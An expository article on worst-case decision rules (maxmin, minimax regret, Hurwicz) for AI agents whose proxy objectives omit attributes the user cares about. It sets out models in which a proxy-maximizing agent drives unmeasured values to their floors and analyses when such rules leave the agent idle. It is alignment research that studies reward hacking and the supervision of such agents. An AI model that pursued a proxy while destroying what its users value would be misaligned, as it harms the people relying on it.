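# Worst-case robust objectives for AI agents with unmeasured attributes

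## Incomplete objectives and worst-case rules

A worst-case robust objective directs an AI agent to choose the course of action that does best under the least favourable assumption about something its designers do not know. AI safety researchers study such objectives because designers usually do not fully know what the goal should be. They give the agent a goal that covers only some of what people care about, and an agent that pursues it hard enough can damage the rest. Assuming the worst about what is missing can guard against this damage, but it can also leave the agent idle, because the worst imaginable result of any action may always look worse than doing nothing.

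### What objectives leave out

Most of the formal work models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the usual components: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step. A policy is the agent's complete rule for choosing actions in each situation. The objective is the quantity the agent tries to maximize, typically the expected sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. This framework does not specify where the reward numbers come from.

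An AI agent's objectives come from people, who care about many things. An attribute is one feature of the world that the user cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a content recommender whose designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take money and effort to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers therefore build the objective from revenue and engagement quality. This is a proxy objective, which is the objective the agent receives and depends on only some of the attributes. The true objective is what the user wants, counting every attribute, and in this example it is the sum of all four. Diversity and well-being are omitted attributes, which matter to the user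 but do not appear in the agent's objective.

This causes harm in the example because the attributes compete. The squares of the four values can add up to no more than 100, a limit that represents finite attention and screen space, so raising two of them eventually means lowering the others. True utility rises, levels off and then falls, and it ends below its starting point whichever pair of attributes the designers choose.

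Why not write down all four? Lawyers and economists have long asked a similar question about contracts. A complete contract would state what each party owes in every possible state of the world, and hardly any real contract does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday. The promise doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. The drafters may not have thought of the hurricane, or they may have decided that another clause was not worth the trouble. A term may also be missing because it concerns something no court could verify.

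Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart to each of these in the design of AI objectives: side effects nobody foresaw, engineering nobody wanted to pay for, and quantities that no known technique can turn into a workable reward. Designers may also leave gaps deliberately, planning to revise the reward once they know more, just as contracting parties plan to renegotiate. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Law and custom fill gaps in human contracts with implied terms, but an AI agent has no equivalent unless somebody builds one. A worst-case rule is a crude candidate for that role.

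Unforeseen attributes are harder to handle. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer who designs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. The robot then encounters lava, which the engineer had not considered. The reward function's value for lava is arbitrary, so the robot may drive into it. If a designer knows that the objective omits community well-being, they can list it as something the agent should be pessimistic about. They can't list lava without having thought of it, so pessimism about lava has to come from another source.

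### Three things to be unsure about

A worst-case rule requires an uncertainty set, which is the collection of possibilities the rule covers. These are most often possible true objectives or agent behaviours. Papers that use the same terms can still differ in what they include in this set.

One source of uncertainty is what the user values. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that people struggle to put numbers on the strength of their preferences, yet a reward function requires such a number for every state and action. Users also easily confuse a state that is good in itself with one that leads somewhere good. Their uncertainty set therefore contains every reward function consistent with what the user has revealed so far. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) present a more recent version in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward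 Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They start from a reference policy, meaning a known, tolerated policy from which the agent may depart. They treat any function that has a given correlation with the proxy over the situations that policy visits as a possible true reward, and train the agent against the worst of these functions.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the human's utility function is fixed, and the uncertainty is instead about how the robot will pursue its objective. The human knows only that the robot will increase the proxy objective. The uncertainty set therefore contains every feasible path along which the proxy increases, including paths that ruin content diversity for a small gain in revenue.

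Finally, it may be that no one knows exactly how the world responds to an action. Grand-Clément mostly studies this case, with known rewards and uncertain transition probabilities. In one of his examples, an agent has two actions. One leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, and an imagined adversary decides beforehand which is which. An agent that must stick to one fixed rule can do no better than flip a coin each time, but an agent with a memory can guess once, observe the result, and reach the good state in every later round. So an agent can still do well under a worst-case assumption about the world if its observations reveal how the world responds.

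The three need different remedies. Asking the user more questions reduces uncertainty about values but does not help when a robot's methods are unpredictable.

### Maxmin and minimax regret

Write $V(\pi,u)$ for how well policy $\pi$ does if possibility $u$ is the true one, with $u$ drawn from the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$. Maxmin picks the option whose worst outcome over the uncertainty set is best:

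$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\ V(\pi,u)$$

Minimax regret, a rule that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, looks at shortfalls instead. The regret of a policy under $u$ is the gap between it and the policy that would have been best had one known $u$. The rule picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\ \Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',u)-V(\pi,u)\Big]$$

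A small example shows how they differ. Suppose the choice is between letting an agent act and switching it off. If it acts without harming the omitted attribute, the user gains 5. If it acts and harms the attribute, the user loses 3. Switching it off yields 0 either way.

| | Omitted attribute unharmed | Omitted attribute harmed | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +5 (regret 0) | −3 (regret 3) | −3 | 3 |
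| Switch off | 0 (regret 5) | 0 (regret 0) | 0 | 5 |

Maxmin compares −3 with 0 and switches off. Under minimax regret the comparison is between 3, the price of having acted when harm followed, and 5, the gain forgone by switching off when all would have been well. Three is smaller, so the agent acts. (With a weighted coin available, minimax regret would act with probability 5/8 and bring the largest regret down to just under 2. Maxmin would still never act.)

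Under maxmin, the agent still switches off if +5 becomes +5,000, because the rule compares only the worst entry in each row. If −3 becomes −6 instead, the agent also switches off under minimax regret. With the original numbers, someone willing to assign a probability to harm would act whenever it was below 5/8. Neither rule uses probabilities, and people use these rules when they do not trust any probability they could assign.

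Regan and Boutilier prefer regret because it counts against a policy only where some other policy would have done better. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes a related argument about agents that learn the wrong goal in training. If one training environment offers little reward under any policy, maxmin gives the agent no incentive to do better than that in any other environment. An environment where no policy can do well produces no regret, so under minimax regret it doesn't remove the incentive to do well elsewhere. However, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that once the uncertainty set has enough reward functions in it, no policy does well in the worst case, even when regret is the measure. For example, if the set contains both a reward function and its exact opposite, a policy that does well under one does badly under the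 other.

### Why there has to be a baseline

The maxmin choice depends on where each objective's zero is set. The table's two columns can be read as two candidate objectives, one for a user who does not mind what the agent does to the attribute and one for a user who does. Adding 10 to every value in the second column makes acting worth 7 and switching off worth 10 to the user who minds. This user still prefers switching off by 3, and Grand-Clément notes the general fact that adding a constant to the rewards leaves a decision process's optimal policies unchanged. But the worst value of acting is now 5, while the worst value of switching off is still 0, so maxmin now selects acting. The added constant changed which objective is the worst case, even though neither user's preferences changed.

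Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem when they planned against a worst case. If one action has a value of zero under every candidate objective, the planner picks it unless an alternative is better under all of them, and which action gets the zero is usually an accident of the encoding. They conclude that rewards need a reference point and consider several, including the robot's starting state and the behaviour that the proxy produced in training. Setting the starting state's value to zero makes the robot stay where it is when the candidate objectives disagree strongly, which they consider an advantage.

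A baseline is the course of events that counts as zero gain: the agent switched off, or a known behaviour continued. Inaction means staying at the baseline. With $\pi_0$ as the baseline policy, maxmin over gains becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\ \big[V(\pi,u)-V(\pi_0,u)\big]$$

and any added constant cancels. It cancels in regret too. As *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023) explains, minimax regret is the same kind of calculation with the best possible policy for each $u$ in place of a fixed baseline.

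Even with the zero point fixed, the decision can depend on the unit used for each user's rewards. Doubling every number for the user who minds again leaves that user's ranking unchanged, but it raises the largest regret from acting from 3 to 6, so an agent using minimax regret switches off. Liu and colleagues deal with both problems by requiring every candidate reward to have the same average and the same spread under the reference policy. This requirement is a convention for comparing possible users, which someone has to choose.

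Keeping to the baseline gains exactly zero under every member of the uncertainty set. Maxmin therefore ranks another policy above the baseline only if that policy gains under every member, so a loss under even one member rules a policy out.

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this differs from a worst case over plain outcomes. It considers an official who decides who should get job training, using data in which unrecorded traits such as motivation affected both who took part and what they later earned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the data show only that a worker would earn between 6 and 10 with training and between 4 and 8 without it. An official who compares worst outcomes offers training, since 6 is more than 4. An official who compares worst-case gains over no training does nothing, because the gain could be as low as 6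 minus 8, a loss. Jin and colleagues write that this rule "avoids intervention in the presence of ambiguity". Minimax regret favors training, because training can fall short by at most 2 and withholding it by as much as 6.

When the baseline is a known behaviour, inaction means continuing that behaviour rather than leaving the machine idle. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) criticises earlier safe methods for offering only two results, a new policy with a provable improvement or the old one unchanged. A baseline scored as zero can still be harmful. For example, a recommender that keeps its present ranking may already be wearing down community well-being.

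### When inaction is a mistake

When does a worst-case rule choose inaction, and is inaction then a mistake? For maxmin, the answer to the first question depends on which objectives the uncertainty set contains. If the set is broad enough, every departure from the baseline is worse than the baseline under at least one of them, so maxmin chooses inaction. In the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the maxmin solution is to switch the robot off immediately.

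Whether refusing to act is sound depends on whether the possibility that rules out action belongs in the set. If users might really hold that objective, or the agent might really behave that way, refusing can be sound. If the possibility is included only because nobody had grounds to exclude it, the user gives up the benefits of acting for protection against something that was never going to happen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) notes that even the choice with the smallest worst-case loss may lose too much, and recommends collecting more feedback where possible and accepting a weaker guarantee otherwise. On that view, inaction can be reasonable while waiting for more feedback but wrong as a permanent policy.

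A proof that a worst-case rule leads to inaction identifies the assumptions responsible, but it cannot show that real agents or users satisfy them. Arguments from axioms help assess whether a reasonable person should adopt the rule, but they do not determine what belongs in the uncertainty set. Other proofs add an assumption, such as a limit on how much harm the agent can do, and derive how much useful action it allows.

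In small simulated worlds, the experimenter knows the true objective and can measure both needless caution and damage. But the experimenter also chose the omitted attribute and how much it could be damaged. Trained networks are a harder test because the training procedure only approximates the worst case and may get it wrong. Field data on what happened to unmeasured attributes after people began rewarding the measured ones can show how often the pessimistic assumption comes true outside a model. These data mostly concern people and organisations, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. Still, if unmeasured attributes usually survive, a rule that always assumes their ruin gives up a great deal for little protection.

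## Proofs that maxmin switches the agent off

The proof that maxmin leads to inaction takes only a few lines, but it depends on a model of what the agent can do, and on some parts of that model much more than others. The same model gives results about what happens when nobody intervenes, which explain why anyone would consider a rule as cautious as maxmin.

### An agent that pursues part of the goal

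Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the state of the world by $L$ numbers, one for each attribute the user cares about. True utility $U$ rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay fixed. They model limited resources with a cost function $C$, which also rises with every attribute, and only states $s$ with $C(s)\le 0$ are feasible. Each attribute has a floor $b_i$, the lowest value it can take.

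The user can change the world only through a robot. They give it a proxy objective that depends on $J$ of the $L$ attributes, with $J < L$, and the robot moves the world along a continuous path of feasible states on which the proxy approaches the highest value that resources and floors allow. The user knows nothing else about the path. If they switch the robot off, the world stays as it is.

In the recommender example, the sum of the squares is again limited to 100. Every floor is set at 0, because below zero an attribute's square grows as the attribute falls and so no longer measures the resources that attribute uses. The system begins with little revenue or engagement quality but plenty of diversity and well-being. The table shows one path on which the robot raises revenue and quality together by taking resources from diversity and well-being.

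| Revenue, quality, diversity, well-being | Proxy (revenue + quality) | True utility (sum of all four) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early trades raise utility. Increasing revenue from 1 uses little of the budget, because the square of a small number is small, so a slight cut in diversity frees enough. By the end, the trades reduce utility, because increasing revenue from 7 to 7.07 uses a full unit of the budget, and to free that unit the robot has to cut diversity from 1 to 0. This last 1 percent or so of the proxy's rise lowers utility from 16, its initial value, to 14.1.

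Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 generalizes the last row of the table. If the path converges to a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase a proxy attribute and score higher, so the path would not have converged.

That need not be bad, since the gains in the proxy attributes might outweigh everything lost. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which they eventually do not. For every level of utility $u$, the set of feasible states (ignoring the floors) that the user values at $u$ or more must be compact. Compact here means that the set contains its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. A large enough change to the world in any direction therefore makes it either infeasible or worth less than $u$ to the user.

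The theorem is that compactness holds exactly when, for every proxy that omits something, every omitted attribute and every utility level, a low enough floor under that attribute guarantees that the robot eventually takes utility to that level or below. The proof that compactness is sufficient is short. Among the feasible states worth at least $u$, one has the highest proxy value. If the floor is low enough, the robot can start from that state, cut the omitted attribute a bit further and raise the proxy again. Since the robot keeps going until the proxy is as high as possible, it ends with a higher proxy value than any feasible state worth at least $u$, so its utility must be below $u$. This applies to every path the robot might take, including the gentlest.

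Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a form of diminishing returns as one sufficient condition for compactness. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase takes. Compactness follows if sensitivity never rises and shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, provided two other conditions hold. Utility and resource use must each be a sum of separate terms for the attributes, and an extra unit of any attribute must always take at least some fixed amount of resources.

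### How much the compactness condition explains

The recommender example can't show unlimited harm, because with floors at 0 its utility never drops below 0. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives a better example. The user cares about happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, true utility is $x+y$, and resources require $2^x+2^y\le 20$. The proxy is happiness alone. With a floor of 0 under beauty, the robot ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0, for a utility of about 4.25. With a floor of −10, happiness rises only to 4.32, while utility falls to about −5.7. With a floor of −100, utility ends near −96.

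Neth also gives a case in which compactness fails and the proxy does no harm. Let the resource limit be $x+y\le 5$, true utility $x+2y$ and the proxy $y$. Each extra unit of $y$ requires giving up one unit of $x$, the omitted attribute, but is worth twice as much, so the trade raises true utility however far the robot goes.

Neth has two objections to compactness as an account of when proxies fail. The first is that it is too weak, because the theorem guarantees harm only if some floor is low enough, and the actual floor may not be. In the happiness example with floors at 0, the utility of a user who begins at (2, 2) rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. In the recommender example, pursuing revenue and quality to the end also leaves the user better off, raising utility from 8 at (2, 2, 2, 2) to 14.1.

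The assumption is also too strong because it rules out every utility function with a lower bound. If utility cannot fall below some value, every feasible state is at least that good, and the feasible states are unbounded below. But if we map $x+y$ into the range from 0 to 1 without changing which states the user prefers, utility still rises and then falls.

Neth replaces compactness with two balance conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every best feasible state keeps at least one omitted attribute above its floor, so a robot that drives all the omitted attributes to their floors misses the best outcome. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is now above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present state. Pursuing the proxy must then eventually leave the user worse off than they began.

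Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary, as the recommender example shows. At (1, 1, 7, 7) the condition fails for diversity, because a state with no diversity and the other three attributes at 5.77 has a utility of 17.3, more than the 16 at (1, 1, 7, 7). By symmetry, it also fails for well-being. The robot still lowers utility to 14.1, because it gives up both diversity and well-being.

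Neth acknowledges that these results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm occurs. That limits their use as an argument for never starting the robot. The path in the table passes through a state worth 20, and a user who stopped the robot there would have gained 4.

### Why the worst case is always a loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell allow for running the robot for a while and then stopping it. At regular intervals, the user looks at everything that has happened so far and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. Their Proposition 3 is that the maxmin choice is to switch the robot off immediately, for a gain of zero.

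Suppose the user starts the robot with a proxy that includes attribute $j$ and omits attribute $k$. One path open to the robot changes the two at these rates:

$$\frac{ds_j}{dt}=\varepsilon,\qquad \frac{ds_k}{dt}=-\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

The proxy rises, because it depends on $j$ and ignores $k$. For small $\varepsilon$ the path is affordable, since cutting $k$ frees far more than the rise in $j$ uses. If utility is the plain sum of the attributes, the change after time $t$ is

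$$\Delta U = t\left(\varepsilon-\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

and this is negative for any $\varepsilon$ below 1. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, one unit of time brings a gain of 0.1 and a loss of 10. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ the gain is 0.01 and the loss 100.

The argument doesn't require utility to be a sum. For any utility function that rises with every attribute, shrinking $\varepsilon$ makes the gain in $j$ vanish while the loss in $k$ grows, so utility eventually falls below its starting value. Inspecting more often doesn't help, because for any interval above zero, a small enough $\varepsilon$ lowers utility before the user looks. Running the robot therefore has a negative worst case for every proxy the user could pick, compared with exactly zero for sending OFF at once.

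The argument uses neither compactness nor either balance condition, so Neth's objections to Theorem 2 do not apply to it. Proposition 3 also needs only one bad path, whereas Theorem 2 concerns where every path ends up. A robot that would have taken the route through (5, 5, 5, 5) therefore stays off, because the user cannot rule out that it wouldn't.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result "unsatisfying and unsurprising". It is unsurprising because the user assumes almost nothing about the robot. It is more useful to add assumptions back one at a time and see which change the result.

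### Which assumptions force the robot off

The rate $1/\varepsilon$ is unrealistic, since nothing real does harm at unlimited speed, but capping the speed does not stop maxmin from switching the agent off. Suppose no attribute can change by more than 1 per unit of time and the user inspects every 0.1 units. The robot can let diversity fall at the full rate of 1 while revenue rises at a rate of 0.001. By the first inspection the user has lost 0.1 in diversity and gained 0.0001 in revenue. The cap makes the worst loss small, which may be all a sensible person wants, but maxmin still ranks zero above a small loss.

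Floors have a similar effect. The proof needs a slight repair when they are present, because diversity can fall only as far as its floor. From (1, 1, 7, 7) with floors at 0, the worst path takes both omitted attributes, diversity and well-being, to 0 while revenue and quality barely move. Utility drops from 16 to just above 2, a loss of almost 14. If the user instead chose diversity and well-being as the proxy and omitted revenue and quality, which can each fall by only 1, the worst loss would be almost 2. Maxmin would still switch the agent off, because the worst case is still a loss. The worst case stops being a loss only when every omitted attribute is already at its floor.

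There is one exception, which requires a floor and a user who cares only about the final state and never intervenes. From (2, 2, 2, 2), the worst path soon lowers utility from 8 to just above 4, but the model also has the robot eventually push the proxy as high as it will go, which brings utility to 14.1. This user can therefore count on a gain of about 6 and should start the robot even under maxmin. The model doesn't limit how long this takes, so a user who cares about utility on any particular date has no such assurance.

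The proof relies on the robot being wasteful, since along the fatal path it destroys a great deal of one attribute and gets almost nothing for it. If the robot instead cut diversity only as much as raising revenue required, then from (1, 1, 7, 7) it would at first give up about a seventh of a unit of diversity for one more unit of revenue, so even the least favourable small step would be a gain for the user. The paper's repairs for a robot that may still trade attributes away assume that the robot avoids this waste. That assumption does not help everywhere, because from (7, 7, 1, 1) the same robot gives up seven units of diversity for each unit of revenue.

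Some worry about a wasteful robot is reasonable, because an agent whose objective ignores diversity has no reason to protect it, and its carelessness could well do the user more harm than good. But the agent also has no reason to wreck diversity for a ten-thousandth of a unit of revenue. Proposition 3 requires that extreme case to be possible, and the model allows it only because the user knows nothing about the robot except that the proxy is rising, which isn't true of anyone who has watched the system run before.

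The remaining assumption is that switching off does no harm. In the model, the world freezes when the robot stops. Consider a recommender already in service at (6, 6, 1, 1), with a utility of 14, and suppose that switching it off would cut revenue from 6 to 1. Stopping leaves the user with 9. Letting it run leaves at least 12, because the omitted attributes can fall by at most 2 in total, so maxmin keeps it running. This result also requires a floor on the omitted attributes. Without one, the loss from running would have no limit, and maxmin would switch the recommender off however large the fixed loss from stopping.

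### Objectives that omit nothing

Measuring every attribute would remove the omissions that cause the trouble, but the proxy could still be flawed. Neth points out that the model covers only proxies that omit attributes. A proxy could also include every attribute but combine them crudely, for instance by adding $x$ and $y$ when the right weights are unknown. He presents this as a limitation of the model rather than his main criticism, and still considers proxies with missing attributes worth studying.

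Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study a proxy objective that is crude but complete. It rises with every attribute the user cares about, as true utility does, and differs from true utility only in how it trades one attribute against another. They call a proxy catastrophic to level $\eta$ if expected true utility ends at or below $\eta$ as the agent's optimization power grows without limit, whatever method the agent uses.

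If the range of feasible states is bounded, a complete proxy that is catastrophic to level $\eta$ exists exactly when some state on the Pareto frontier has a true utility of $\eta$ or less. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible states from which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. An agent whose objective rises in every attribute always ends on the frontier, and Cross and colleagues show that every point on the frontier is the unique best state for some objective of this kind.

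The recommender's frontier includes the state with revenue at 10 and everything else at 0, where utility is 10, less than the 14.1 the user gets from a proxy that ignores diversity and well-being. The system can end up close to that state without a strange objective. If the proxy is a weighted sum in which revenue counts a hundred times as much as each of the other three attributes, revenue ends just under 10, the others at about 0.1, and utility at 10.3.

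The outcome can't get much worse than that in this example. The lowest utility is 0, with every attribute at its floor, and no objective that rises with all four attributes leads there. For a complete proxy to reach the worst feasible state, the feasible region must contain a point that is neither better nor worse than any other point in every respect (ties allowed). A rhombus tilted the right way has such points at two of its tips. Cross and colleagues regard shapes like this as possible but unnatural.

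They also drop attributes and ask how closely the agent's values must match the user's across states. In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. The user values the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last causes a crash. An agent that agrees on the first three but values the crash at 1 will choose the crash. If the number of states is finite and the user regards none of them as perfect, an agent can be wrong about only one state and still choose the worst one. If the states form a continuous range, a proxy can match true utility within any tolerance on all but an arbitrarily small share of them and still be catastrophic, because it can have a narrow spike at the worst state.

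These proofs show that bad proxies exist but give no probability that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this about the spike, which they don't think is a natural function to learn. Under maxmin, however, a bad proxy counts however improbable it is. Suppose a user knows only that the recommender's objective rises with all four attributes, and cares about where it ends up. The worst end point is worth 10, so this user would leave the system off at (1, 1, 7, 7), where they already have 16, and switch it on at (2, 2, 2, 2), where they have 8. Covering every attribute therefore limits the inaction to users who already have more than the worst point on the frontier would give them.

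The agent can also apply maxmin itself. Suppose it knows the four attributes, follows instructions faithfully and is unsure only how much weight the user gives to each. From (2, 2, 2, 2), it can move to (5, 5, 5, 5), which makes every possible user better off. At (1, 1, 7, 7), the budget is already spent, so raising any attribute means lowering another, and some possible user cares enough about the lowered one to end up worse off. Under maxmin, this agent makes the improvements that harm no possible user and then stops.

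### When the set contains opposites

All of this takes for granted that more of each attribute is better. For unforeseen attributes, like the lava in the earlier example, the agent may not know even that much. Suppose that the uncertainty set contains some possible objective $v$ and also its exact opposite, $-v$. Measure both as gains over being switched off, so that shutdown scores zero under each. If a policy $\pi$ changes the expected value of $v$ by $\Delta_v(\pi)$, it changes the expected value of $-v$ by the same amount in the other direction. Its worst case can therefore be no better than

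$$\min\{\Delta_v(\pi),\,-\Delta_v(\pi)\}=-|\Delta_v(\pi)|\le 0$$

No policy beats shutdown, and any policy that makes a difference to $v$ does worse.

A robot that makes coffee also warms the kitchen slightly, which one possible user likes and another dislikes equally. Brewing makes the second user worse off, and under the maxmin rule the coffee's value to everyone else doesn't count. If only the warmth is in doubt, the robot might find a way to brew without changing the temperature, but by the maxmin rule that would only tie with doing nothing. If we add a pair of possible users with opposite preferences for each other thing the robot could affect, such as noise, steam or the number of clean cups, the rule allows only behaviour with the same expected effects as staying off.

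Here the agent stays idle because its list of possible users is too broad. This can happen even to a perfectly competent and obedient agent that is neither fast nor wasteful, and inspecting it more often would make no difference. In return, maxmin gives a strong guarantee that no objective in the set loses in expectation, provided the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions and of its absence.

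Whether the set should include the opposites depends on the attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude them by assuming that utility rises with every attribute, which is reasonable for community well-being. Someone who asks for coffee has also given good evidence that they don't hate it. But there may be no such evidence about a side effect that nobody thought of beforehand, and an agent might include both signs because it has no grounds for leaving one out.

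### Regret on a set that is too large

Opposites defeat minimax regret too, although in a different way. Alexander Turner proves this in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, using a measure that does not depend on the units or the zero point of the reward function. For a reward function $R$, let $V^{*}_R$ be the value of the best policy, $V^{\min}_R$ that of the worst and $V^{\pi}_R$ that of the policy in question. Proportional regret is the share of the attainable value that the policy loses:

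$$\frac{V^{*}_R-V^{\pi}_R}{V^{*}_R-V^{\min}_R}$$

Proportional regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. Negating the reward function swaps best and worst, so a policy with a proportional regret of $x$ under $R$ has $1-x$ under $-R$. The larger of $x$ and $1-x$ is at least one half. So if the set contains a reward function and its negation, and the agent's choices affect the value it gets under that function, every policy loses at least half of the attainable value in its worst case.

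A designer can easily end up with such a set. Suppose the designer allows every reward function whose values lie in some interval, say between 0.4 and 0.6 in each state. Reversing one of these functions and shifting it back into the interval gives another function in the set. Turner's bound therefore applies however narrow the interval is, because proportional regret does not depend on scale.

The simplest illustration has two states, between which the agent can move freely. One possible reward function rewards time spent in the left state, and the other rewards time spent in the right. Alternating between the states loses half the attainable value under each function, and over a long run no policy has a better worst case. Staying on the left loses nothing under the first function but everything under the second, which is the largest possible loss. Under minimax regret, the agent therefore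 keeps moving. Under maxmin over gains, with staying on the left as the baseline, it stays still, because alternating would halve the value for a user who prefers the left state. A large set of reward functions can thus make the guarantee from minimax regret too weak to be of much use, but it doesn't push the agent towards inaction.

Everitt and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2017 for agents with a corrupted reward channel, where the observed reward may differ from the true reward. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to an agent that doesn't know its user's reward function, because this is equivalent to having a channel with unlimited corruption. For any policy the agent follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

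Armstrong and Mindermann prove that watching the user's behaviour is not enough for the agent to shrink the set. They separate a person's reward function from their planner, which is how the person turns goals into actions, well or badly. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Someone who loses every game of chess may be a terrible player who wants to win or an excellent player who wants to lose. Both explanations fit every game, but their reward functions are exact opposites. So an agent that assumes nothing about people's rationality cannot remove $-v$ from its set by observing them, however long it watches.

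Turner's theorem applies to an agent that learns nothing more about the true reward, but the dissertation also considers a supervisor who can later replace the agent's policy with the right one. If the supervisor steps in after $t$ steps and the agent can always return to its starting state within $k$ steps, worst-case proportional regret is at most $1-\gamma^{t+k}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor per step. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $t=k=10$, the agent loses at most about 18 percent of the attainable value, even if every reward function is possible. The bound doesn't cover an agent that has to make an irreversible choice before the supervisor steps in, and in that case the correction can come too late to help.

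## Decision theory: rival rules and their axioms

A designer who finds maxmin too severe can still take worst cases into account by using a different rule. Statisticians and economists have proposed several rules for choosing without reliable probabilities, and since the 1940s they have argued about which ones a sensible person could adopt. Most of them had experimenters or investors in mind, but their arguments also apply to agents with omitted attributes.

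### One decision under several rules

Suppose a company lets an agent re-rank a share $a$ of its recommendations, anywhere from none ($a=0$) to all ($a=1$). At full strength the agent brings in one unit of revenue and changes an omitted attribute, community well-being, by an unknown amount $w$. The company knows only that $w$ lies between $-W$ and $W$. Acting at strength $a$ is worth

$$a(1+w),\qquad -W\le w\le W$$

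and leaving the ranking alone is worth zero. (The example and its thresholds are original calculations, not results from the literature.) If $W$ is below 1, the harm can never outweigh the revenue, and all the rules recommend full strength. They disagree once $W$ is above 1.

Under maxmin, the worst value of acting is $a(1-W)$. This is negative for every $a$ above zero, so the agent does nothing.

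Minimax regret has two ways of being wrong to consider. If $w$ is above −1, full strength would have been best, and an agent that held back regrets $(1-a)(1+w)$, which is largest at $w=W$. If $w$ is below −1, doing nothing would have been best, and the regret is at most $a(W-1)$. The first falls as $a$ rises and the second grows, so the largest regret is smallest where they are equal:

$$(1-a)(1+W)=a(W-1)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad a=\frac{1+W}{2W}$$

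At $W=2$ the agent acts at three-quarters strength. As $W$ grows, the strength falls towards one half but never reaches it. The worst-case loss is $(W^2-1)/(2W)$, which is roughly $W/2$ for large $W$ and grows without limit.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951 that scores each action by $\alpha$ times its worst case plus $1-\alpha$ times its best case. Here the score is $a(1+W-2\alpha W)$, so the agent acts at full strength if $\alpha$ is below $(1+W)/(2W)$ and otherwise does nothing. The fraction is the same as before because both rules depend only on the gain of $1+W$ at one end and the loss of $W-1$ at the other. An agent with $\alpha$ at one half or less acts however large $W$ is. With $\alpha=0.6$, the agent stops acting once $W$ reaches 5.

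A fourth rule applies maxmin to probabilities instead of outcomes. Suppose the company's best guess about $w$ is a probability distribution (a prior) with an average of zero, but it thinks a share $\varepsilon$ of that prior could be wrong in any way. The least favourable prior puts that whole share on $w=-W$, so acting is worth $a(1-\varepsilon W)$. The agent acts at full strength if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/W$.

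| | $W=2$ | $W=10$ | $W=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin: strength | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax regret: strength | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| Minimax regret: loss in the worst case | 0.75 | 4.95 | 50 |
| Hurwicz: acts if $\alpha$ is below | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| Maxmin over priors: acts if $\varepsilon$ is below | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

A company that trusted its best guess completely would act at full strength in every column and risk a loss of 99 in the last one.

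If $W$ has no known bound, the agent is idle under maxmin, under Hurwicz's rule with $\alpha$ above one half, and under maxmin over priors with any doubt about the best guess. Under minimax regret it still acts at half strength, but its possible loss is unlimited. Changing the rule therefore helps a good deal when $W$ is 2, but when $W$ has no limit the designer has to choose between an idle agent and one that risks an unlimited loss.

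### Wald's opponent and Savage's complaint

Abraham Wald brought the worst-case rule into statistics. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), he treated an experiment as a game in which the statistician picks a procedure and Nature picks the true state of the world. He granted that Nature can hardly wish to harm anyone. But because the statistician doesn't know what Nature will choose, Wald thought it not unreasonable to behave as if Nature were an opponent, at least when no prior exists or the statistician doesn't know it. This argument is modest, and it would be stronger for an AI system that might actually be working against its user.

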